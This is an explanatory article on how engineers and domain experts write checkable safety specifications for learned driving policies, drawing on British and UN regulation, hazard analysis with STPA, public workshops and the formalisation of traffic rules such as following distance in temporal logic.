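# Writing Safety Specifications for Learned Driving Policies with Domain Experts

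## What a safety specification for a learned driving policy is

A learned driving policy is a trained model, usually a neural network, that uses sensor data or other information available to the vehicle to produce a path to follow or commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. A safety specification states what the vehicle must always, never or eventually do, precisely enough for a computer to check whether a drive satisfies it. Domain experts, who know driving, traffic law or vehicle safety, supply the content, and engineers then make it precise.

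The need for a separate statement grew as developers changed how they build these vehicles. For more than two decades, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), the dominant design was a rule-based pipeline with separate subsystems for sensing, prediction, planning and control. An engineer could find out what such a car would do at a stop sign by looking up the rule in the planner. Tesla, Rivian and others have since moved towards large networks trained on driving data. These networks consist of numerical weights and have no written rule for stop signs that an engineer could look up.

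### What goes in and what comes out

The inputs to a learned driving policy vary a good deal. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, list camera images, laser and radar returns, the car's own speed, detailed maps, the intended route and sometimes an instruction in words. Some policies output steering and throttle commands directly, but most recent ones output a trajectory, a series of future positions that an ordinary controller then follows. A trajectory is easier to check than a steering command, whose effect depends on the car's speed and how its controller responds. Software can test a trajectory for collisions or for leaving the road before the car moves.

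Some policies do not take camera images as input. In ChauffeurNet, built at Waymo (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), a separate perception system first finds the other road users. The network then receives a drawing of the scene from above, which shows the lanes, stop signs, traffic-light states, speed limits and route, and represents every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian as a box. From this drawing, it produces the car's future positions, headings and speeds.

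Other policies go from camera images to a path. *RedLight-VLA* (Sai Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained at Qualcomm. It takes five frames from a front camera, covering about half a second, along with the car's recent motion and its route, and produces a path for the next five seconds. Ordinary path training gives this network no information about which traffic light or stop line governs its lane, so the Qualcomm team also trained it to predict the state of both and gave extra weight to examples of braking and pulling away. Together the changes cut the share of red lights at which the planned path overshot the stop line from 7.3% to 6.8%, while false stops at green rose from 3.2% to 3.9%.

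The object list makes a specification easier to write because it already gives the distance to the car ahead as a number. But the list omits a small obstacle that the perception system does not detect as an object, so neither the policy nor a checker using the same list can react to it. A camera policy might still swerve around that obstacle, but another instrument has to measure the distance to the car ahead before anyone can tell whether the car kept the required gap.

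In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues recommend specifying the behavior of the whole vehicle, such as its position, speed and distance from other things, rather than its perception. They consider it very hard, if not impossible, to write a formal specification for a task that mimics human perception. For example, nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are a pedestrian.

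### What training leaves unstated

Developers train most of these policies by imitation. They record people driving and adjust the network until its path lies close to the recorded one. The score is the average distance between the two paths and includes no traffic rules. Sai Sudhakar and colleagues point out that if hard braking makes up 2% of the recording, it supplies only a similarly small part of the training signal, however dangerous a missed brake may be. Guan and colleagues stress that the recorded path is also just one driver's choice on one occasion. Other paths may have been as safe or safer.

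ChauffeurNet's training set held 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving, with no collisions. Bansal and colleagues therefore called the instruction to avoid collisions only "implicit" and did not expect it to generalise well. They also describe a subtler failure, in which a network that receives its own recent motion as input may learn to stop at a stop sign only when it is already slowing down, because the human driver always was in the recordings. When the network drives on its own, it never begins to slow, so it never stops. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning with learned models of the road, calls this general problem causal confusion, in which the policy learns something that accompanies the expert's action instead of the reason for it. A comparison with recorded drives could easily miss the fault, because the car in the recordings is always already slowing.

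A high average score can hide rules that a driving policy rarely or never follows. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) trained a policy by imitation in the CARLA driving simulator, then checked its predicted actions against selected parts of the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to the rules of the road. The policy passed 92.9% of the checks overall. It kept a safe following distance in 75–87% of cases, depending on the conditions, but a safe speed on ice in only 43.6%. It never slowed for pedestrians in the scenes that required it. The demonstrations came from a scripted software agent, so the pedestrian result is weak evidence about cars that learn from people. The policy failed on ice because it copied demonstrations that broke the rule, and that explanation applies more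 readily to cars that learn from people.

The main alternative is to train on a reward, a score that the designer defines and the policy learns to maximise by trial and error. A reward looks more like a statement of requirements, but Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found that published rewards had alarming implications when taken literally. Of the nine for which they could calculate the relevant totals, seven gave a higher score to a drive that ended in a crash halfway than to a car that stayed parked. None of the nine required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The rewards came from research papers, one of them about a racing game, and the survey is five years old. But the weakness is built into the method, because a reward adds things up. Enough progress can outweigh a crash, and anything the designer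 left out has no effect on the score.

Dagda and colleagues next added the traffic rules to the reward. Their best version slowed for pedestrians in every test scene, but following distance improved by only two to four percentage points. Even when a rule is part of training, someone still has to check whether the policy follows it.

Tesla, by contrast, describes safe distances and obedience to traffic signals as "emergent properties" of imitating good human driving in its *Article 39* submission, an undated request for European approval of its driver-assistance system FSD (Supervised). It calls this approach incompatible with rules-based regulation and offers statistics instead, including 40–69% fewer major collisions than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Those figures are for cars with a human supervisor, and Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons do not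 control for weather, traffic density or time of day. Even at face value, a low collision rate does not show whether the car follows any particular rule. In the same document, Tesla asks for permission to exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to match surrounding traffic. That may well be safer, but if so, someone with the authority to allow it should make that decision and put it in writing.

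### From "drive safely" to something a computer can check

Two competent people can watch the same drive and disagree about whether it was safe, and the phrase "drive safely" is too vague to settle the disagreement. Traffic rules help less than one might expect. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) cites Rule 163 of the Highway Code, which tells a driver who is overtaking to return to the left "as soon as you can" without cutting in. People can follow that rule as written, but a version for a computer has to specify how soon to return and how many metres count as cutting in.

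A trace is the time-stamped record of one drive, real or simulated. It might include the car's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the colour of the traffic light, sampled ten times a second. A predicate is a yes-or-no condition on a single moment of the trace, such as "the gap ahead is over 40 m". If three successive readings of the gap are 43, 41 and 39 metres, the predicate is true for the first two and false for the third.

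A specification combines predicates over time. For example, Seshia and colleagues' specification for an automatic emergency brake requires the vehicle's distance from surrounding objects to exceed a set minimum at every moment when the vehicle is moving. Without the condition about moving, a car waiting at a red light would break the rule whenever a pedestrian walked past its bumper.

For safety rules, the sense of "specification" that matters is a statement that a trace either satisfies or violates. Engineers often use the word more broadly. The international standard that Abeywickrama and colleagues quote defines a specification as "a detailed formulation that provides a definitive description of a system", which could cover security or passenger comfort.

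Every specification also needs to state the conditions it covers. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to drive. According to Abeywickrama and colleagues, most developers considering deployment rely on a carefully defined ODD to keep the task manageable. A following-distance rule for dry motorways can leave out ice, as long as something reliably stops the car from driving itself when the road freezes.

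### A proof of the wrong rule

Verification checks whether the policy meets the specification, and validation checks whether the specification states what the experts and the law require. It's easy to do one well and forget the other.

In January 2022 Tesla recalled up to 53,822 cars, by the count of NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, over a feature known as the "rolling stop". The feature let a car pass through an all-way stop junction without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* lists the seven conditions that had to hold:

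- The driver had switched the feature on.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there either.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

This function was programmed rather than learned, but suppose a learned policy behaved the same way, and a mathematician proved that it would roll through a junction only when all seven conditions held. The proof would be correct, but the car would still be driving past stop signs without stopping, which is illegal even at an empty junction. More proof would not uncover the mistake, because the mistake is in the statement being proved. A traffic lawyer or a driving examiner would spot it on a first reading.

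The opposite failure, in which a policy breaks a rule that nobody disputes, is more familiar. For example, in 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that had entered junctions against a red light with FSD engaged, some of them after stopping completely. Four of the crashes caused injuries.

### Three uses of a specification

The most ambitious use of a specification is to prove, before deployment, that the policy meets it. This requires mathematical models of the vehicle, including its network, and of its surroundings. The result is either a proof that covers every drive the models allow or a counterexample, which is a particular drive that violates the specification. Such proofs are mostly infeasible for large networks in real traffic. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, report that one leading family of methods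 has succeeded mainly on small simulated systems such as drones and simplified cars. A proof also depends on assumptions about other drivers, and it no longer holds when a real driver does something the model ruled out.

Testing in simulation requires much less than proof. Software runs the policy through many scenes and evaluates the specification on each trace. In falsification, the software searches for a scene in which the policy breaks the rule. This works on policies far too complicated for proof and finds real faults, but failing to find a violation does not guarantee that none exists.

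A runtime monitor can evaluate the specification while the car drives, and call for the driver to take over or stop the car when a rule fails. Some monitors also forecast the next few moments so they can warn before a violation occurs. A runtime monitor checks the car's behavior in actual traffic rather than in a model of it, but it still depends on the sensors. If they miss a vehicle, that vehicle is absent from the trace, and the monitor can't detect violations involving it.

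### The experts and the order of the work

No single profession knows enough to write the rules. British law holds automated vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent driver, and driving examiners know what that looks like from the passenger seat, including when hesitation becomes a fault. Lawyers know which texts bind the driver, what exceptions they contain and how courts have read them. Police officers have seen how drivers break the rules, and they have seen the aftermath. Safety engineers know about braking distances, sensor delays and how components fail.

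Experts are needed again after the engineers have finished. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, describe how legal experts check that formal rules still reflect the intent of the law and that the thresholds engineers added are legally defensible.

The work has six stages. Here is the rule about keeping a safe distance at each of them:

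1. Gather: the experts point to Rule 126 of the Highway Code, which concerns the gap a driver needs in order to stop safely if the vehicle ahead slows or stops, and add what they know about rain, ice and heavy vehicles.
2. Formalise: engineers replace "safe" with a number of metres that depends on speed and conditions, and write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time.
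3. Rank: the group decides what the car should do when another driver cuts in and the gap vanishes, and records in a rulebook, a set of rules with a priority order, that avoiding a collision comes before restoring the gap.
4. Connect to the policy: developers put the rule into the training reward, as Dagda and colleagues did, or have software reject any planned path that comes too close.
5. Validate: the experts look at drives that pass and fail, and might object that Dagda and colleagues' version, which applies only the largest of its adjustments, asks for no more room in fog on ice than in the worse of the two alone.
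6. Revise: after a crash or a near miss in which the car kept the required distance throughout, the group works out what the rule left out and changes it.

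## Gathering requirements from law, regulators and driving experts

Elicitation means gathering requirements systematically from documents and people. It makes sense to start with the documents, partly because the law makes some requirements mandatory, and partly to avoid asking driving examiners questions that a statute already answers. The sources can be compared using one ordinary manoeuvre, in which a car with a learned policy has to pass a bus stopped at the kerb and somebody may be about to walk out from in front of the bus.

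### Binding law

Statutes come first because no expert can waive them. In the bus example, British law sets a numerical speed limit and forbids the car from crossing some road markings. Most of the remaining law is a standard of conduct. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless when it falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous when it falls far below. Courts apply that standard after the event, to a particular driver on a particular road. A lawyer who has read the judgments can give a team a good sense of what counts as careless or dangerous, but can't find in them the right speed for a new encounter with a bus.

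The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a test for the vehicle itself. A vehicle passes only if it can travel autonomously both "safely and legally", according to the Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). A team therefore needs legal requirements even when breaking them would do no harm, as with a rolling stop at an empty junction.

Some legal duties assume that a person is in the car. In *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), a guide for firms that want to run vehicles without a safety driver, the Department for Transport expects these vehicles to break Regulation 107 of the Construction and Use Regulations 1986, which concerns leaving a motor vehicle unattended. The firm must apply for an exemption, explain why it cannot comply, and describe the measures it has put in place instead. A specification team could use the same procedure for every duty a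 driverless car cannot perform as a human would, because it requires the team to write down each duty's purpose.

### Type-approval rules

The European Union uses type approval, which means an authority must approve a vehicle model before anyone may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets a procedure for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, and the United Nations has now produced rules meant for a much wider group of countries.

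On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two texts on automated driving systems, with support from Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, while Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 also accommodates countries that don't. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A 30 July notice from the United Nations (2026) gives the participating countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. Each country decides how much of the GTR to write into its own law.

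Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that both texts require the system to comply with traffic laws and be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must demonstrate this in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. An approval authority reviews the safety case under the regulation, while the GTR allows an assessor designated by the country to review it. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety cases and later monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

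The wording on driving behaviour is correspondingly broad. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft GTR, quotes the requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The draft also required the system to detect and respond to relevant objects and events, and to try to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid. Sidley notes that it set no objective, quantitative performance requirements. If a pedestrian walks out from in front of the bus and the car hits them, two engineers could read the quoted requirement and still disagree about whether the car's driving caused the collision.

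According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, draft guidance on the texts goes a little further by asking manufacturers to explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, taking national differences into account. One option is a reference driver. For example, a manufacturer could model a skilled person who takes three-quarters of a second to start braking, and require the car to avoid every crash that this person would have avoided. Another option is a list of behaviours that a competent and careful driver would show. The guidance favours neither approach and lets manufacturers combine them. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same benchmark while leaving different gaps beside the bus, each for defensible reasons.

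The guidance also shows how easily a reasonable rule can prohibit normal driving. One paragraph of the draft regulation concerns unreasonable disruption to traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records that in April 2026 Britain proposed rewording the guidance on this paragraph to make clear that a car may join a motorway, slow for traffic lights or wait to turn across oncoming traffic. All of these can force other drivers to change speed, so a literal rule against making others change speed could prohibit them.

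The working group lists remote assistance and a standard vocabulary for describing the ODD among the topics that the first versions do not address, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*. Without that vocabulary, "urban roads in light rain" can mean different things in different safety cases. The group expects at least two rounds of amendments, GlobalAutoRegs reports, so a team that works from these texts should note which version it used.

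### Driving manuals and examiners' criteria

Official manuals describe driving situations more concretely. Rule 206 of the Highway Code tells drivers to go carefully and slowly past bus stops because pedestrians may emerge suddenly, and it mentions ice-cream vans for the same reason. This is the first source to identify the particular danger in front of the bus, but it does not define "slowly".

In the Code, "MUST" and "MUST NOT" mark rules backed by statute, while "should" marks advice, which a court may take into account but which is not an offence to ignore. The team should record which kind each rule is, since a lawyer will want to know when two rules conflict. The Code is also written for human drivers, so it tells them to check the mirrors before pulling out around the bus. A car with cameras on every side doesn't need mirrors, so the team should instead write down the requirement that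 the car detect whether a motorcyclist is already overtaking.

Driving examiners have a further advantage over most experts, because their employer trains them to agree with each other. In Britain, the Chief Driving Examiner sets a uniform standard, and supervisors check that examiners keep to it. The *Guide to assessment and marking* from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) describes how examiners compare the driving they observe with a set of competencies, paying attention to the candidate's decisions about safety. If five examiners give five different answers about the bus, the disagreement probably comes from the situation rather than from their personal ideas of good driving.

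According to the Department for Transport, DVSA and the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), which approves vehicle types, have applied the examiners' assessment framework to automated vehicles and produced a set of behavioural competencies. Officials will first use these competencies to assess applications for commercial pilots without a safety driver. The department expects the competencies to support full authorisation later.

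Examiners' criteria transfer fairly well to learned policies, since a car's position, speed and signals look the same from outside whoever is driving. But a short drive is much weaker evidence of a learned policy's general competence than of a person's. A British driving test lasts about 40 minutes, and it works because a person who drives sensibly for that long can usually handle many other situations. Dagda and colleagues' policy never slowed for pedestrians, yet an examiner who met none during the test would have thought well of it. The examiners' list of competencies is therefore more useful to a specification team than the length or format of their test.

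The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering an assessment for automated lane-keeping systems that defines a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for examiners at CBR, the Dutch driving-test organisation. A team can recruit people who meet this standard, ask them to drive past the bus, and measure the gap they leave. The standard is noticeably higher than the one in RDW's earlier idea of a driving licence for vehicles, which Compact describes and which included a virtual test against an average human driver. However, these recruits show how a good human drives with human eyes and reactions, and a car with different weaknesses may need to drive differently.

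In his talk *Towards Autonomous Driving*, RDW adviser Mark Vroegop (2024) said it is also key that a vehicle's behaviour be recognisable, understandable and predictable, which skill alone does not ensure. A car that stops abruptly behind the bus for ten seconds and then speeds past may hit nobody, but the driver behind cannot predict what it will do.

The Dutch research organisation TNO (2025) proposes expressing what society expects of a driver as measurable parameters, then finding the range of each parameter that corresponds to competent human driving. The resulting criterion shows where a driver, human or artificial, needs to improve. TNO also suggests using it to select which recordings of human driving to train on, which would keep some bad habits out of the training data.

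### Hazard analysis

Driving manuals cover the dangers that human drivers meet. A hazard analysis starts from the harm a particular vehicle could do and works back to what the vehicle must do to prevent that harm. *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), by the British engineering company HORIBA MIRA, takes a first step of this kind. It lists hazards of road transport in general, such as a collision between the automated vehicle and another object, and gives a safety goal for each. "Avoid collisions" is a necessary goal, but it's much too broad to check a drive against.

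System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, produces narrower requirements. It treats an accident as a failure of control, whereas older methods tend to look for a broken part. This suits learned policies, which can get into accidents even when every component works. The four steps below apply the analysis to the bus.

1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is the death or injury of a person. The hazard is that the car passes the bus so fast, or so close, that it cannot avoid someone who walks out.
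2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of which part commands which and what information comes back. The policy sends a path to a controller, which works the steering and brakes. The perception system sends back a list of nearby objects.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. Analysts take each command, here the command to slow down, and consider four ways it could be unsafe: the policy never gives it, gives it when it does harm, gives it at the wrong moment, or stops it too soon. The car might fail to slow at all. It might brake hard for nobody with a cyclist close behind. It might slow only once the pedestrian is visible, or speed up again before its front has cleared the bus.
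4. Work out how each could happen. Take the failure to slow. A person hidden by the bus is not on the object list. Recordings of human driving contain very few moments when somebody stepped out, so the policy may have learned to treat the hidden space as empty.

That last explanation involves no malfunction, so it falls outside ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctions such as a radar that stops working. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise while everything works as designed, either because the design is inadequate for the situation or because people misuse the system in a foreseeable way. It calls the circumstance that sets off such a hazard a triggering condition, which here is a stationary bus that hides the footway. The British pilot guidance refers assessors to both standards, although it apparently misprints the number of the second.

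The analysts can now write a requirement, and a little arithmetic shows what it has to contain. Suppose the pedestrian becomes visible on reaching the side of the bus and walks straight out at speed *w*. With a sideways gap *g* between the bus and the car, they reach the car's path after *g*/*w* seconds. The car is travelling at speed *v*, takes *t* seconds to react, and brakes at a rate *a*, so it needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*a* to stop. If the car is further away than that when the pedestrian appears, it can stop in time. If it is closer than *v* × *g*/*w*, its front will already be past. The dangerous case lies in between, and it disappears when

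*g* ≥ *w* × (*t* + *v*/2*a*).

With a reaction time of half a second and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, the gaps come out as follows.

| Speed of the car | Gap needed for a walking adult (1.5 m/s) | Gap needed for a running child (3 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 2.6 m |
| 20 mph | 1.9 m | 3.7 m |
| 30 mph | 2.4 m | 4.9 m |

This calculation is crude and ignores, for instance, someone who walks into the side of the car. But it turns "carefully and slowly" into a trade-off between speed and sideways gap. A first version of the requirement might read: "When a stationary vehicle hides the footway beside its path, the car shall choose its speed and sideways gap so that it can stop short of, or be past, anyone who walks out at up to 1.5 metres per second."

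The analysts cannot derive the 1.5 from arithmetic alone. A car that allows for a running child needs nearly a full lane of space at 20 mph, and with only 2 metres to spare it would have to pass at under 5 mph. Perhaps a competent driver does that only outside a primary school at half past three. The analysts don't know, so they need to ask people who do. They also need outsiders because STPA finds only the dangers that the participants can imagine.

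### What Britain learned by asking

Britain has been trying since June 2025 to establish what "careful and competent" means for automated vehicles, and the published record is detailed enough to judge both the method and the result. The 2024 Act requires a statement of safety principles, which ministers will use to decide whether a vehicle may drive itself. The Department for Transport gathered material for the statement through a written call for evidence and a set of public workshops.

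The call ran from 10 June to 1 September 2025 and asked 39 questions. The official summary, also titled *Automated vehicles* (Department for Transport, 2026), records 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. Eleven came from safety and road-user groups, nine from insurers, seven from vehicle developers or manufacturers, five from legal organisations and two from the emergency services and police. The summary records none from disability groups, academia or the vehicle supply chain. An open call attracts organisations with staff to answer it, and suppliers of cameras and radar could have told the department a good deal about what a car can measure.

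Respondents mostly described careful and competent driving through behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and avoiding harsh braking, and did not clearly define it. They also disagreed about how high the standard should be. Some thought the human standard was not ambitious enough for a machine, while others thought it was already higher than average driving. Industry respondents objected that nobody had defined a measurable standard above it. A specification writer could more directly use one contribution, a "speed, space, surprise, consequence" model with measurable criteria for things such as speed management.

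The Department for Transport hired DG Cities, Reed Mobility and DJS Research for the workshops, which brought together 84 members of the public in Leicester, Stirling, and in and around the Norfolk village of Acle. Each place had one session for drivers and one for non-drivers. The department's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) sets out the plan. Participants talked about their own roads, watched a video and questioned an expert before the phrase "careful and competent" was introduced. They then sorted scenario cards, discussed a journey to hospital, and sorted types of evidence by how much they would trust each one.

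Separating drivers from non-drivers revealed a disagreement that a mixed group might well have hidden out of politeness. Most drivers in all three places thought the majority of British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did, and several of them described feeling unsafe on local streets. Participants generally supported the "careful and competent" benchmark, but many found the words vague, and their support depended on understanding that it meant something better than an average driver.

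Some answers are already close to requirements. Non-drivers in Leicester wanted a driver who "leaves space", those in Stirling wanted one who keeps away from the pavement, and those in Acle mentioned braking in plenty of time. An engineer can measure all three, but "nice", an answer from drivers in Stirling, is harder to measure.

From the written responses and the workshops, the department drew five themes: vehicle control; anticipating, perceiving and reacting to hazards; obeying traffic rules; interacting with other road users; and adapting to road conditions. It published ten draft principles in June 2026. In short form, self-driving vehicles should:

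1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. maintain control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety in Great Britain for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
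10. suit the territory in which they will operate.

Consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026.

The principles vary a lot in how much they help someone writing a specification. A single trace can show that a car broke a speed limit, which comes under the first principle, but not a breach of the sixth, because improving road safety for everyone is a property of a whole fleet over years. The third covers the bus, but the wording of its explanatory note, "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action", leaves the team to work out the gap and the speed. Under the tenth, comparisons with human drivers, and data derived from them, should represent comparable places and British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. A developer who trains a learned policy on recordings from Phoenix or Shanghai would therefore have to justify using them.

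The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it for good reasons. Early British deployments will be too small to give statistically significant results, local collision records are not always reliable, and crash figures arrive only after the decision to authorise. But the alternative assumes, as the department openly states, that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will together be as safe as those drivers. The list of behaviours came from people describing how people drive, so it could easily omit a failure that no careful human would commit, such as waiting properly at a red light and then driving through it, as some Teslas did.

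### Running a session

A specification team has less money than a government department and a narrower question, and it can learn from both exercises.

The requirements a team gathers depend largely on whom it invites. For the bus, the obvious choices are a driving examiner, a traffic lawyer, a police collision investigator and a safety engineer who knows the car's braking and sensor delays. A bus driver, who has watched thousands of passengers step into the road, would be more useful than another engineer. So would someone who uses a wheelchair or a white cane. Under the draft principles, vehicles should be considerate around disabled people, but no disability group had answered the call for evidence. The researchers also had trouble recruiting rural non-drivers, for whom the journey to a venue in Norwich was a barrier, and only 11 came. People who can't drive are often the hardest to bring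 to a meeting, so a team that wants their views should go to them.

The people who will build the system should attend too, mainly to listen. They can tell the group at once when a proposed rule depends on something the car cannot detect, such as whether a pedestrian has made eye contact.

Abstract questions are useful at the start for learning what people care about before anyone has steered them, but they rarely yield a threshold. Concrete scenes work better, especially if the facilitator changes one detail at a time, such as putting the bus outside a school, adding rain, or widening the gap from 1 metre to 2. To find a limit, an interviewer can ask a driving examiner at what speed they would fail the candidate. The interviewer can also ride with the examiner and have them talk through what they notice, since experienced drivers do many things they would never think to list.

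Workshop participants who considered road incidents often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. This reaction is natural once people know there was a crash, but it sets a standard that no driver could meet. To counter it, a facilitator showing clips of driving scenes can stop each clip before the outcome, ask what the car should do next, and include plenty of clips in which nothing goes wrong.

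The materials facilitators show can also influence participants' opinions. In the British workshops, a graph that placed careful and competent driving well above average driving made people more favourable to the benchmark, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have raised support above what the wording alone would have produced. A team should keep its slides and cards with the results so that later readers can tell which opinions participants already held.

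Both British exercises recorded disagreement. Of the 54 respondents to the call for evidence who answered a question about using the principles to inform safety requirements before deployment, 41% agreed with the department's account, 26% disagreed and most of the rest took neither side. The summary gives reasons on each side, but because respondents were self-selected, the percentages mostly reflect who wrote in. The workshop report gives no ratios, because its sample was not representative, and instead attributes views to groups, which is more useful for writing rules. For example, it notes that not everyone agreed with one item from the Acle non-drivers, about avoiding hands-free calls that reduce attention.

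The ten principles left out much of this detail. The same Acle group listed "not speeding" and also driving to the conditions "rather than strictly to the speed limit". They may have meant that a good driver goes slower than the limit on a bad road, which is consistent with not speeding. If anyone meant that a good driver sometimes goes faster, that contradicts the first draft principle. A quick follow-up question would have settled which they meant. For each requirement, a team should write down the scene, the proposed threshold, who objected and why. If the examiner accepts 1.5 metres per second for the pedestrian and the bus driver wants 3, the record should contain both numbers and both reasons, rather than an average of 2.25 that neither of them proposed.

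Knowing when to stop interviewing is harder. Researchers usually stop when new sessions no longer produce new material, but that works only if later participants differ from earlier ones. A team that stopped after Leicester and Stirling would have heard repeatedly about observant, considerate drivers and could reasonably have thought its list complete. The drivers in Acle then added blind bends, narrow lanes, and the judgement that in some conditions a competent driver does not set out at all. A better check is to compare the answers with the ODD and the table of unsafe control actions, and to continue until somebody with relevant experience has considered every entry in both. A team whose car will never leave central Leicester can postpone the blind bends, provided that the ODD excludes them in writing.

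## Turning a traffic rule into a formula

After elicitation, a team has sentences, scenes and proposed thresholds. To check drives automatically, the team has to turn these into a formula that a computer can evaluate on a trace. The work has seven steps: read the legal text and its commentary, split the rule into a condition and a duty, name the predicates, fix the thresholds, choose a logic, write the formula, and list the assumptions. The rule on following distance is a good example to learn from because it is a single sentence in the law and several research groups have formalised it.

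### Reading and splitting the rule

Section 4(1) of the StVO, Germany's road traffic regulations, requires drivers, as a rule, to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. The sentence gives no numerical distance. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, explain that traffic rules are usually imprecise because courts have to judge cases with incomplete evidence. They therefore read the statute together with court decisions, a legal commentary and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty on which many national traffic laws are based.

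Before writing any logic, they restated each rule as a more exact sentence in ordinary language so that lawyers could compare it with the law. Their sentence on following distance adds a fixed time for restoring the gap after another car cuts in, which isn't in Section 4(1).

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) splits a rule into a condition, which states when the rule applies, and a duty, which states what it then requires. If a rule has no condition, its formula starts with "always". The method then looks for exceptions elsewhere in the law and adds each one to the condition, preceded by "and not".

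Their ban on passing on the right needs several such additions. Under German law, the ban does not apply on lanes that branch off the main carriageway, on acceleration lanes, in dense traffic, or in built-up areas unless the road is a motorway. The condition for the ban becomes "not on a diverging lane, and not on an acceleration lane, and not in dense traffic, and (not in a built-up area, or on a motorway)". Without the brackets, a computer would normally group the "and" parts first, and being on a motorway would be enough to trigger the ban, even in a traffic jam.

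The distance rule is easier to split. The condition is that another vehicle is ahead in the same lane, and the duty is to keep a large enough gap. The phrase "as a rule" means there are exceptions, which someone has to find.

Some rules contain several duties that apply at different moments. *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues, 2022) picks out the "objectively checkable clauses" of Highway Code rules and sorts them by when they apply. Some clauses must hold throughout the trace, and others must hold at, just before or just after a reference moment, such as when a turning car crosses the end of a side road. For a left turn, a checker can check whether a pedestrian is in front of the car at the reference moment and whether the car was signalling beforehand.

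### Naming the predicates

Software needs a definition of every term in the condition and the duty. In Maierhofer and colleagues' motorway rules, one vehicle is in front of another if its rear bumper is further along the road than the other's front bumper. Two vehicles are in the same lane if each occupies any part of it. A lorry straddling a lane marking is therefore in two lanes, and drivers in both have to keep their distance from it, which seems sensible, though the statute doesn't specify this.

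Engineers and lawyers may define even an ordinary noun differently. Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, who worked with a carmaker and a law firm on German motorway rules, give the example of "vehicle" in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2023). An engineer might train the perception system only on road vehicles with wheels, while a lawyer's definition may not mention wheels. The car might then misbehave near vehicles on rails. The group needed more than 600 terms for its rules. It assumed that the car could recognise about half of them directly, and defined the rest in terms of those.

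The duty in the distance rule is harder to formalize, because it requires the following car to be able to stop if the car ahead brakes hard. On most drives the car ahead never does, so no reading in the trace directly shows whether the following car could have stopped. The predicate "the gap is safe" therefore has to be calculated from the cars' present speeds and positions.

### Fixing the threshold with RSS

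The best-known calculation comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed the rules. The calculation assumes a worst case in which the front car brakes hard and the rear car speeds up during its driver's or software's reaction time, then brakes until it stops.

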